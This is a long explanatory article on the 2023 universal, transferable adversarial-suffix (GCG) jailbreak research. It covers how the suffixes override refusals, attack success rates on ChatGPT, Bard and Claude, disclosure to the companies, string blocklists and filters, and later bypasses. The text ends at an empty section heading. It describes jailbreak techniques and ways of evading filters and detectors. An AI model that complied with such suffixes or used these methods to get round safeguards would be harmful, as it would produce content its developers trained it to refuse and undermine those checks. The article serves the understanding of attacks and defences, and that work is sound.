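# How AI providers responded to published adversarial suffix strings

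## What is an adversarial suffix, and what was published in July 2023?

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that makes a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. The user types the request in plain language and adds the string at the end. An automated search finds the string, which looks mostly like noise to a human reader. Adversarial suffixes are one type of jailbreak, a term for any input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

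People had been writing jailbreaks by hand for months before four researchers, three of them at Carnegie Mellon University, showed on 27 July 2023 that a computer could generate them automatically. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) reported that strings found on small, downloadable models also worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, though hardly ever on the newest Claude. The researchers had notified the companies before publication. The companies have said little about how they responded, and much of the evidence comes from outsiders.

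### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which reads and writes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses all the tokens so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. The chatbot adds one of these tokens to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends.

Kolter (2023) described two stages of training in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a talk on the July paper he co-wrote. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in internet text, some 10 trillion tokens by his rough guess. That text includes a lot of material that no company wants its product to repeat. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a refusal. From a few such examples,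 the model learns to refuse harmful requests in general.

This works well in ordinary use. The knowledge from the first stage stays in the model, though, and developers have "just kind of plastered over it", as Kolter put it. In Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, similarly compared this to a pleasant mask on something huge and scary.

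*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) later located the weakness more precisely. It measured how far safety training had shifted the predictions of Llama and Gemma models at each position in a reply, and found that most of the shift was in the first few tokens. Even a model with no safety training will probably continue refusing once its reply has begun with "I cannot", because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by teaching only the opening, and apparently that is mostly what it does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of most current methods. As a result, the training has little effect on how a model continues a reply that has begun with agreement.

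### What the suffix does

The July 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues used a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, to find adversarial suffixes. GCG runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download (so its maker cannot change the copies already in use). Zou and colleagues set a target opening for the model's reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, rather than any particular harmful text. The search altered the suffix one token at a time, using the model's internals to choose which changes to try and keeping those that made the target opening more likely. The restatement matters because a suffix that merely changed the subject could also make the model begin with "Sure".

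Once the model had produced the opening, it usually went on to answer. Asking for the same opening in plain words was far less effective. When forbidden requests came with an instruction to start with "Sure, here's", GPT-3.5 answered 5.7% of them and GPT-4 answered 13.1%, while the Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 answered none.

Two years later, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) helped explain why these near-gibberish strings work. The researchers generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2, a small Google model, and traced how each one acted inside it. Chat software puts a few fixed marker tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, and the suffix exerts its influence there. In some layers of the network, it supplied nearly all the information that reached those markers from earlier text, while the harmful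 request contributed almost nothing. When the researchers cut the path from suffix to markers, the attacks consistently failed. Even when they wrote the agreeable opening into the reply themselves, the cut still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes, so a suffix does more than make the model start with "Sure". These findings come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot check whether the large commercial models work the same way internally.

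Two properties made this laboratory result a problem for the companies. The first is universality, which means that one suffix works on many different requests. Zou and colleagues optimised single suffixes over 25 harmful requests and then tested them on 100 others. The suffix for Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot, got the model to answer 98% of the new requests, and the one for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat did the same for 84%. Universality is a matter of degree, and Ben-Tov and colleagues define it as a suffix's success rate across a set of harmful instructions, 741 in their study. They optimised each suffix on only one instruction. Most still worked on more than 2% of the set, and the best worked on 20 to 60%.

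A suffix transfers when it is found on one model and also works on another. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking Meta's open model when Zifan Wang, one of the four researchers, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. Trying a suffix on another model only requires copying and pasting it. Nobody has established why suffixes transfer. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models but not those on the others. Kolter's preferred guess is that all these models learned from much the same internet text and picked up the same odd patterns, which mean nothing to people but help a model predict text.

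### The transfer figures

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that an attack gets answered. To measure it, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful instructions and, for a separate test, 500 harmful strings. They counted an instruction as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at carrying it out, which sometimes took human judgement. For the commercial models they used 388 instructions. These are the results, in per cent:

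| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Three suffixes joined | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude-1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude-2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the ensemble column, which favors the attacker because it counts a request as answered if any of four strings worked (three separate suffixes and the long one made by joining them). PaLM-2 also had eight tries per string, because its settings gave a different answer each time, so its 66.0% is not directly comparable with the other rows. The paper's introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two GPT models, and another passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%, but the table has the fullest breakdown. A single suffix did considerably worse than the ensemble, but still raised the share of requests GPT-3.5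 answered from under 2% to nearly half.

Claude 2's 2.1% is eight requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues warned against reading the column as a ranking of safety training, because suffixes found on a model trained to imitate ChatGPT should work best against ChatGPT. They suggested testing this by training a similar imitation of Claude and searching for suffixes on that, but did not run the test. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface stopped some attempts. The one Claude 2 success shown in the paper needed some manual preparation of the conversation as well as the suffix.

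These numbers are for the models of July 2023, and later measurements are much lower. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reported GCG transfer rates of 15.5% to GPT-3.5 and 17.0% to GPT-4, using a different test set-up. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested newer commercial models with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These strings surrounded commands hidden in material that an AI agent reads. That task differs from getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

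Results also differ between papers partly because of how they score success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that judging a reply by how it begins gives substantially higher success rates than having a strong model judge its meaning. Success rates also vary by target model, even when the attacker has full access to it. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG run directly on the target model succeeded on 77% of requests with Mistral and 5% with Llama-3-8B.

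### What became public

Zou, Wang and colleagues released their code, the benchmark and some working strings. They showed several of these strings next to ChatGPT's answers on the project's website, choosing examples vague enough to do little harm, and *The New York Times* printed one. The paper quotes only fragments of suffixes and omits the detailed dangerous passages from the sample replies. Metz (2023) reported in the *Times* that the researchers held back other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. Kolter told WIRED that they had thousands of these strings.

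"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" defended publication on the grounds that the technique was simple, that its parts were already in the literature, and that any determined team would have found it. It also argued that publication added little harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating. Even if these arguments are right, withholding strings protected little, because the released code produces new ones.

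### Exploits, vulnerabilities and where a provider can act

Security engineers distinguish a vulnerability, the underlying weakness, from an exploit, a particular input that takes advantage of it. Each published suffix is an exploit, and the vulnerability is whatever in the model lets such strings override its refusal. Kolter compared the problem in WIRED to a buffer overflow, a programming flaw in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use that flaw for many different purposes. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the faulty line of code, which stops every exploit that depended on it. Nobody has found the equivalent of that line in a language model, and Zou and colleagues doubted on their website that providers could ever fully patch the behaviour.

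A company that runs a chatbot can intervene at four points: the input text, the model's training, the output and the user's account. The crudest input filter is an exact-string block, which refuses any input that contains a listed string or matches a fixed text pattern (a regular expression, or regex). A filter can instead measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model; unreadable strings usually score high. The company can also train a classifier, a separate model that labels each input as allowed or blocked. All of these filters will also block some harmless inputs, and the share of harmless inputs that a filter blocks is its false positive rate.

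Training changes the model itself, so it addresses the vulnerability most directly. The best-known approach, adversarial training, generates attacks and teaches the model the correct response to each. In image recognition, where researchers have worked on the same problem for a decade, it reduced accuracy so much that, Kolter said, hardly anyone accepts the trade-off. A classifier can also check the reply before or while the user sees it, and a harmful answer is recognisable however strange the prompt was. The provider can slow down, warn or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. However, account logs show only the attempts made with a suffix and not the search for it, which runs on the attacker's own hardware.

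A company that hosts its model can intervene at all four points. Meta released Llama 2 for download, so it could intervene only through training before the release.

### Who is attacking

How well any of these measures works depends on the attacker. The easiest attack is to copy a published string, which takes no skill or equipment but gives uneven results. When Kolter demonstrated one on GPT-3.5 in December 2023, he told his audience to expect it to work about half the time. Blocking exact strings stops this attack completely, as long as the copied string is on the blocklist.

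A slightly more persistent user might change a few characters of the suffix, or leave it alone and reword the request. One of the paper's authors reworded the requests that GPT-3.5 had still refused, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them answered. An edited suffix may no longer match a listed string, but it may also stop working, because the search tuned every token.

The third attacker generates a new suffix, which requires the released code or something like it, an open-weight model and a powerful graphics processor. In the agent experiments of Hofer and colleagues, one search took about an hour and a half on a single high-end chip, and a search for a string meant to work across many tasks took about 22 hours. This attacker can also be fully adaptive, meaning they know or probe the defence and change the attack to suit it. If the provider has put a detector in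 front of the model, the attacker can search for a string that gets past both. Zou and colleagues expected this to be no harder than attacking the model alone, based on what had happened to detectors in image recognition.

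## What were the companies told before publication?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic apparently learned of the attack only a few days before the public did. Five short passages describe the notice, four of them by the researchers themselves. All five put it before publication, but they differ over who received it and what it contained:

| Account | Recipients | Material | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, introduction to the paper | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | "Preliminary results" | Before publication |
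| Zou and colleagues, ethics section | Organisations hosting the closed models in the study | Results of the study | Before publication |
| Zou and colleagues, project website | Companies hosting the closed models in the study | Results of the study | Before publication |
| Metz, *New York Times* | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | "Methods" | Earlier in the week of 27 July 2023 |
| Kolter, talk of December 2023 | The companies, without names | Not specified | "A little bit beforehand" |

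The accounts disagree most clearly about Meta. Zou and colleagues named it in their introduction, but their ethics section and website mention only companies that host closed models, and Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Metz also left Meta out. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, listed all four companies, but it was relaying the researchers' own claim. Meta may well have received the early results anyway. The researchers may have left it out of the ethics section and website because both passages predict that the printed examples would stop working, which only a company that hosts its model could ensure. None of the five passages mentions notifying the makers of Falcon, MPT, ChatGLM and the several other open models the researchers attacked.

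Metz is the only source for the timing. The paper came out on a Thursday, so "earlier in the week" means at most three days before publication, or four if the researchers wrote on the Sunday. Metz did not attribute this to anyone, though Kolter's phrase from December is consistent with it. The word "preliminary" allows for an earlier contact in which the companies saw some results before they saw the method, but nobody has described one.

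Google may also have learned of the attack from its own researchers. In the first version of the paper, Zou and colleagues thanked Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr for discussions during the project and for comments on several drafts. The project's website lists both men as co-authors from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. At least two Google researchers therefore knew about the attack before it became public, probably well before. It is unclear whether they told the team behind Bard.

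Nobody has reported the exact day of the notice, who received it at each company, which strings it included, or whether the code came with it. There is also no report of a company asking for more time. The missing list of strings matters most for judging how the companies responded, because a company can blocklist a string only after seeing it.

### What the companies said

Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told Metz that the company appreciated the researchers' disclosure. No other company's quoted statement mentions being notified. Wong added that OpenAI was "consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks", which describes ongoing work rather than a specific response to the disclosure.

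Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy and societal impacts, came closer to addressing the attack itself. He told Metz that Anthropic was researching ways to thwart attacks like these and that there was "more work to be done". In a statement to WIRED, partly reproduced in TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares*, he called the problem an active area of research and said that Anthropic was experimenting with ways to strengthen the guardrails of its base models. Neither set of quotations includes any mention of how rarely the attack had worked on Claude 2.

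Google was the most specific about its defences. Its spokesman Elijah Lawal told Metz that the company had built important guardrails into Bard, "like the ones posited by this research", and would keep improving them. It is unclear which guardrails he meant, because Zou and colleagues had not proposed any. Their paper comes closest in its open questions, such as whether a model trained on these attacks would resist them and remain as capable.

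A Google spokesperson told SC Media that the company was continuing to fine-tune a "Bard Safety Classifier" to detect malicious prompts and had a red team, staff who attack the product to find its weaknesses. The spokesperson said Google also trained the model to resist such prompts and used methods like Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers according to written principles. These measures seem to have been in place when the paper came out. The researchers had measured their success rate on PaLM-2, the model behind Bard, rather than on Bard itself, where the classifier might have stopped some attempts, but they also got a harmful answer from Bard. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who also worked as a researcher at Google, called the paper "a game changer" and told Metz that it could force the whole industry to rethink how it built guardrails.

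Meta seems to have said nothing about the paper. SC Media asked both Meta and OpenAI for comment and printed no reply from either. Metz reported only Meta's general argument that releasing its models openly speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks.

According to TechRadar, OpenAI and Google also told WIRED that they were looking into the findings and working on weaknesses of this kind. In the statements quoted in these reports, no company named a string, set a date or committed to stopping this particular attack. The companies promised general research, testing and improvement, so nobody can later check whether they kept their word. Blocks on individual strings apparently followed, but none of the companies had announced them.

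### Should the researchers have published the code?

Zou and colleagues' case for publication depends largely on how easily another team could have found their method, GCG. The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, is that GCG considers replacements at every position in the string at each step, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position and tries replacements there.

When the researchers gave AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, the same kind of target opening and the same 25 training requests as GCG, its universal suffix also got Vicuna to answer 98% of new requests. The suffixes that worked on ChatGPT were found on Vicuna, so a team using AutoPrompt might have achieved similar results there. This is a guess, because the transfer tests covered only GCG suffixes.

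The results on Llama 2 point the other way. AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 35% of new requests and GCG's on 84%, so a change that looks minor made a large difference. Earlier teams had also tried to attack safety-trained chatbots automatically without finding a reliable method. Zou and colleagues' explanation is that earlier research had mostly tried to fool text classifiers, where a string of junk proves very little, and that chatbots powerful enough to be worth attacking had only recently appeared. If they are right, other people would probably have found the method fairly soon once they started looking, and secrecy would have gained the companies some time, but perhaps not much.

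The researchers noted that people could already misuse chatbots with handwritten jailbreaks, without GCG, and others also described misuse as easy. In April 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* described language models as "ridiculously easy to misuse", with no programming skills required and no known fix. Dan McInerney, a researcher at the security company Protect AI, told SC Media that the guardrails on sensitive questions were "almost pointless" because people got round them so easily. In Kolter's own demonstration, ChatGPT explained how to hot-wire a car. He said that anyone could find such instructions online and that he had no idea whether the chatbot's version would work.

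However, the researchers wrote on their website that companies can often patch handwritten jailbreaks easily, while an automated search like GCG can produce a virtually unlimited number of new attacks. Their claim that this is a serious new threat is in tension with their claim that releasing it changes little. They reconciled the two by limiting the second to the present. Matt Fredrikson, another of the paper's authors, said in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement that the direct harm from a chatbot's toxic answers "may not be especially severe" for now. He was more worried about future systems that would act without human supervision. On this view it was better to publish in 2023, while a successful attack usually produced only unpleasant text. The drawback is that the code will still be available when systems become more dangerous.

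Publication also helped defenders. Fredrikson said that learning to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, and adversarial training cannot start without attacks. Kolter and his co-authors later claimed on the website of Gray Swan, an AI security company, that their paper had sparked a "gold rush" of research. They have an interest in saying so, since Fredrikson is Gray Swan's chief executive, as Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* notes. They also said the research produced new jailbreaks as well as defences. A better argument for publication may be that the public was hearing less about such weaknesses from anyone else. Fortune (2023) reported that August that serious hacks of AI systems, which had regularly made the news a few years earlier, were "now barely disclosed".

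None of the outside experts whom Metz and SC Media quoted objected to publication, but a case against it could still be argued. Most people who might misuse a chatbot could never have written GCG, but many of them can run someone else's program. On this view, the researchers could have published the finding and the success rates immediately, and released the code later or only to people working on defences. Their ethics section does not consider this option.

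Even so, it would probably have slowed only the less skilled attackers, because the paper sets out the whole search in about ten lines of pseudocode. To keep the method from a competent programmer, the researchers would have had to leave out the algorithm too, and then nobody else could have checked their results.

### Why the comparison with software is difficult

Three or four days is very short notice by the standards of ordinary software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and waits, often for weeks or months, before publishing. The delay gives the maker time to write, test and distribute a patch, and the deadline discourages putting it off.

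The notice gave the companies enough time to block the exact strings, which takes an engineer very little work, but not enough to retrain a model, or to build a classifier and measure how many harmless messages it blocks. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier observed that OpenAI could patch the one example he reproduced but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". The researchers do not seem to have expected more from their notice, since they told Metz they hoped the companies would stop the specific attacks in the paper.

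The companies would not have produced a general patch with a three-month deadline either, because nobody knew how to write one. If researchers had to wait for such a patch, they might never publish.

Other researchers had already faced the same difficulty. In February 2023 a team at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, published details of flaws in chatbots built into other applications. The flaws could expose users to false information. The team also reported them to OpenAI and Microsoft, among others, but they were too complex for the companies to fix fully. Publication helped prompt Germany's Federal Office for Information Security to issue a paper on the risks of language models, so organisations using the chatbots could take precautions without waiting for a fix. As late as July 2026, Slashdot quoted Charles Ye, co-author of a paper on how language models identify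 who is giving them instructions, as saying that the flaw he had studied may be "fundamentally unsolvable".

Longer notice might still have given the companies partial protection. Kolter accepted that filtering a prompt, or paraphrasing it before the model reads it, makes an attack much harder when the attacker cannot see inside the system. With a few months' warning, the companies could have tested such measures against GCG before anyone else had the code. They lost that chance because the notice was short, although they might not have used it. Kolter thought that defending a chatbot against these attacks was probably not worth the expense, and that the effort should go into larger systems that process untrusted material.

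One usual reason to delay publishing a security flaw is to give customers time to install a patch. That reason does not apply to a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change for all its users at once. With Llama 2, Meta could only release a more resistant version for people to download. People normally install a security patch to protect themselves from someone else, but the person running a downloaded chatbot may be the attacker, who has no reason to install an update that makes the model refuse more often.

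The Center for AI Safety criticised Meta in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, arguing that open release left the company unable to guard against malicious use. The Center employed Zifan Wang, who co-wrote the paper, and had provided computing power for the experiments.

Open models also limited how much advance notice could help OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. More time would have let these companies prepare their products, but attackers could have kept searching for new suffixes on the copies of Vicuna and Llama 2 they already had.

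## What did the companies block?

OpenAI almost certainly blocked at least one published string in ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic may have done the same in Bard and Claude, but the evidence is thin, and for Anthropic it is only one sentence in a magazine. No company seems to have published a technical account of its block, so outsiders do not know which strings the companies blocked, when the blocks began or how long they lasted.

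### The reports, from July to December

In their paper, Zou and colleagues predicted that the printed examples would probably stop working, because they had told the companies about them. On the project's website, they limited the prediction to "some of the exact strings" and added "after some time". Metz wrote only that the companies "could thwart" the specific suffixes, not that they had done so.

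On the day the paper came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reported in *27th July 2023* that he had tried one of the strings on ChatGPT and that it still worked exactly as the researchers had described. He used LLM, his own tool, which apparently sends prompts to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software uses the company's models. He did not mention trying ChatGPT's web page, where OpenAI might already have blocked the string.

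Within a week, WIRED reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each introduced blocks against the exploits in the paper, but had not found a way to stop such attacks in general. The article was out by 2 August, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) noted it in *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT*. WIRED gave no source for its statement and did not describe how the blocks worked.

Two other publications made narrower claims that week. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that one string from the project's website no longer worked on ChatGPT or Bard. Popular Science reported in *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* that many of the specific examples no longer worked. Both attributed this to the researchers' advance disclosure. Neither described a test, and Zou and colleagues had already predicted this outcome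 for the same reason, so the journalists may have reported a prediction as fact. A single refusal in a quick test would also have been weak evidence of a block, because the best single suffix in the paper got GPT-3.5 to answer fewer than half of the forbidden requests.

Three months later, *Chatbots are so gullible, they’ll take directions from hackers* (Hunter, 2023), published in the Washington Post on 2 November, reported that OpenAI had blocked the strings in ChatGPT after the researchers shared their findings. This is the closest thing to confirmation from a company. An OpenAI spokesman was probably the source, because the statement directly follows a remark by him in *AI chatbots can fall for prompt injection attacks, leaving you vulnerable* (kpopenews, 2024), apparently a copy of the article under another title.

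The other companies did not mention a block in their statements to the Post. Google's spokesman listed much the same testing and training measures that the company had described to SC Media. Anthropic's spokeswoman said the company had teams working to make its models more resilient. Meta, which had apparently not commented on the paper in the summer, said this kind of information was already readily available on the internet.

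The last and most sceptical account is Kolter's. In his talk of 9 December, he said, "I don't think anyone stopped anything except adding a Regex" for the exact string that had appeared in "the article about this". He guessed that the companies did this only because large numbers of users kept sending them that string. He did not say which article he meant, and Metz and WIRED had each printed a different string.

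### Every exploit, or one string?

WIRED reported that three companies blocked the exploits in the paper. Kolter described a narrower fix, a rule against one string, and did not say whether all three companies had added one.

Neither account comes from someone who had seen the rules. WIRED may have learned of the blocks from the three companies, which had all given it statements, but it could equally have learned of them from Kolter, whom it had also interviewed. Kolter's team could try strings from the outside, and was evidently still doing so that autumn, but it could not tell from a failure what had caused it. Kolter also phrased his remark as an opinion.

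The company statements that WIRED printed do not make clear what was blocked. Hannah Wong of OpenAI came closest to describing a block when she referred to "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks reveal, which could mean a list of forbidden strings or fast retraining. MIT Technology Review had already reported in April 2023 that OpenAI added known jailbreaks to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that it would learn to resist them, and used other chatbots to look for ways to break ChatGPT. Wong also mentioned identifying "unusual patterns of activity", which sounds more like monitoring accounts than checking for a particular string.

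If the published strings did stop working within a week, the companies are more likely to have blocked them than to have retrained their models, which takes longer. An outsider could have checked this by adding a published suffix to a harmless question. A model retrained to resist the suffix should still answer the question, whereas a string block would stop it from being answered. Nobody seems to have reported running this test.

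The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. People could copy only the few exploit strings on the website and in the press. A company could have blocked all of these with a handful of rules, or the most popular one with a single rule, and a journalist could have described either as blocking the exploits. The companies may also have blocked several strings in August and dropped some of the rules before December.

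Kolter's account of how narrow the blocks were is probably the more reliable one. He knew the strings, named a specific method, and got a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 live in the same talk. By his remark, he presumably meant that no company had done anything more in direct response to the disclosure. He cannot have meant that nothing else had changed, because he also described a period when ChatGPT stopped his attacks and said Claude 1 was more robust.

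The amount of evidence varies by company. Hunter's report and Kolter's remark both support a block by OpenAI, differing mainly over whether it covered several strings or one. The only evidence of a block by Google is the claims in WIRED and Information Age, and for Anthropic it is WIRED's claim alone. Anthropic also had less reason to hurry, because the suffixes had hardly ever worked on Claude 2.

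### How an exact-string block works

An exact-string block needs no machine learning. Before the model receives a message, software puts the text into a standard form and compares it with the list of blocked strings. The companies have not described their rules, but the rules probably worked roughly this way.

Normalisation puts text into a standard form so that trivial differences do not hide a match. The software might change capitals to lower case, reduce several spaces to one, delete invisible characters, and replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain keyboard versions.

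Metz's article contained the same suffix as the project's website, but with a curly quotation mark, a long dash in place of two hyphens, one space fewer and a misspelled word corrected. A reader who copied it from the newspaper would therefore have sent ChatGPT a different sequence of characters. Normalisation easily reverses the changes to the quotation mark and the dash. The missing space is harder to handle, because the software would have to ignore spaces altogether, and the corrected spelling would need its own entry on the blocklist or a more flexible pattern.

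The software then looks for each listed string anywhere in the message, since the user's own request comes first and could be about anything. Suppose that the list contains `teapot ]] seventeen marmalade -- kindly sideways`, an invented string that has no effect on any chatbot. Here are two messages that a user might send:

| Message | After normalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Tell me a joke. Teapot ]] SEVENTEEN marmalade — kindly sideways` | `tell me a joke. teapot ]] seventeen marmalade -- kindly sideways` | Match, so the software refuses |
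| `Tell me a joke. Teapot ]] seventeen jam -- kindly sideways` | `tell me a joke. teapot ]] seventeen jam -- kindly sideways` | No match, so the message goes to the model |

The capitals and the long dash make no difference, but replacing one ordinary word does. A regex can be more flexible than a plain list. The company could write a pattern that allows any word between "seventeen" and the hyphens, which would catch both messages, or one that matches only a distinctive fragment. The strings in the *Times* and in WIRED share several fragments, so one pattern could have caught both. A more flexible pattern is also more likely to match harmless text.

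Hardly anyone types strings this odd by accident, so the false positive rate should be close to zero. Users blocked by mistake are mostly quoting the string, perhaps by pasting in a news article about the attack and asking for a summary. Checking a message against a list also takes far less computing than having the model write a single word of its reply.

When the software finds a match, it can return a fixed refusal without running the model. It could instead delete the string and pass on the rest of the message, leaving the model to refuse the bare request as it normally would. Deletion lets someone who quotes the string in a harmless message still get an answer. It also gives an attacker less information, since a fixed refusal that always comes back instantly is an obvious sign of a rule.

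The reports do not make clear whether OpenAI blocked the strings on ChatGPT's web page or in the API. The two can use the same model but pass messages through different software first, so a rule on the page may not protect the API. Hunter wrote that OpenAI had blocked the strings "in ChatGPT", which most readers would take to mean the page. But Willison also wrote "ChatGPT" when he was apparently using the API. Zou and colleagues used the name that way too, and warned on their website that their examples came from the API and that the public page might behave slightly differently. Nobody seems to have reported testing the API again after the blocks.

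The value of blocking one string also varies a lot between models. Zou and colleagues used three separate suffixes in the transfer tests. They had found two on versions of Vicuna alone and the third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight model. On the model listed as Claude-1, which was actually the smaller Claude Instant, the third suffix succeeded on 37.6% of requests, compared with only 2.6% for the better of the two Vicuna suffixes. Blocking just the third suffix would also have stopped the long string made by joining all three. The ensemble's success rate on Claude Instant would then have fallen from 47.9% to at most 5.2%. With the same block on GPT-3.5, the attacker would still have had a success rate of at least 34.3%, using just one of the Vicuna suffixes. These figures assume an attacker who has only these strings and does not change them.

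### Other defences that outsiders noticed

Researchers outside the companies also noticed three defences in 2023 that did not look like string blocks. They inferred how each one worked from a chatbot's behaviour, and the companies do not seem to have confirmed any of their explanations.

Claude's chat interface appears to have had an input filter before the paper came out. During their study, Zou and colleagues found that Claude often produced no text in the chat interface, which did not happen through the API. They concluded that a filter was checking messages and blocking inappropriate ones before the model received them. Because they observed this during the study, the filter was not a response to it.

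The filter probably responded to the subject of the request rather than to the suffix. The researchers seemed to get past it by changing some of the request's key terms earlier in the conversation, even though they still used a suffix.

The filter probably did not affect the benchmark figures, because Zou and colleagues appear to have run those tests through the API, where they saw no filter. They set Claude's temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero. Developers can change that setting through the API, but the chat page did not offer it. If they did use the API, the 2.1% for Claude 2 reflects the model's own resistance. The filter also protected the less vulnerable model, since the chat page ran on Claude 2. The suffixes worked far more often on Claude Instant, which was available to businesses through the API.

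OpenAI may have tried checking the output instead. Kolter said his team's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT around October 2023, about two months before his talk. ChatGPT would begin an answer, "backtrace a little bit" and then decline to continue. He thought OpenAI had added a content moderation model, a type of classifier, and later removed it because it disturbed normal use, but he said he did not know whether he could confirm this.

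A separate moderation model is a reasonable guess, since it could interrupt a reply that the user is already reading. If words disappeared from the screen, something other than the language model must have removed them, because a language model can only add to what it has written. But if the first words stayed and a refusal followed, OpenAI might have trained the model to refuse partway through an answer. Kolter's description fits disappearing words slightly better, but it is too brief to rule out a trained refusal.

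His evidence that OpenAI removed the defence is that the attack worked again in December. He offered no evidence for the reason, though it is plausible. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack, and the moderation model wrongly interrupted one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would interrupt about 100 harmless conversations for every attack it could stop. These numbers are invented, but a company with millions of ordinary users would face the same kind of trade-off.

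Kolter also believed that "something" was protecting Claude 2 and that Anthropic had since "backported" it, or added it to the older Claude 1. He did not say what the protection was. Claude 1 had become much more robust since the study, although his team could still break it with a little manual work. By Claude 1 he presumably meant Claude Instant, the model behind the paper's Claude-1 figures.

One of Anthropic's announcements partly supports Kolter's account. *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2*, published on 9 August 2023, introduced a version that "incorporates the strengths" of Claude 2 and resisted jailbreaks better than Claude Instant 1.1 in the company's automated tests. However, the announcement did not mention adversarial suffixes or explain how Anthropic had made the model more resistant.

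Claude 2's resistance is hard to explain from what Anthropic published. When the company released the model that July, it said Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test on a large set of harmful prompts. In the suffix tests, the gap between Claude Instant and Claude 2 was more than twentyfold. The comparison is loose, because the tests and the older models were different, but it suggests that Claude 2 had a particular advantage against transferred suffixes. Part of that advantage may be that it differed more from Vicuna and Guanaco.

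Anthropic released Claude Instant 1.2 thirteen days after the paper came out, and no more than about two and a half weeks after the researchers apparently disclosed their methods to the company. Anthropic had therefore probably done most of the work on the model before learning of the attack.

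## Did altered and new strings still work?

New strings still worked. Within a week of the paper's publication, Kolter had strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard despite the blocks, and in December he got a forbidden answer from ChatGPT again. There is hardly any evidence that anyone got a blocked string working again by editing it. The only first-hand test from 2023 that seems to have survived is described in a comment under a forum post by Elephant0991, and the edited string failed.

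Making a small edit to a published string takes no tools, but a new string requires someone to run a search or share a result from an earlier one. When a string works only after a person has reworked the prompt by hand, its success is partly due to ordinary handwritten jailbreaking, which blocking a list of suffixes could not stop.

| What the attacker used | Source | Date | Model | Interface | Attempts | Result |
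|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited published string | YaBoyMax, replying to Elephant0991 | About August 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Probably ChatGPT's web page | Not stated | Refusal |
| New strings | WIRED | By 2 August 2023 | ChatGPT and Bard, versions not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Worked |
| String of unknown age | Kolter, live demonstration | 9 December 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Probably ChatGPT's web page | One | Worked |
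| Manual work, perhaps with a suffix | Kolter, remark in the same talk | By December 2023 | Claude 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Worked |

All four reports are anecdotal.

### Edited strings

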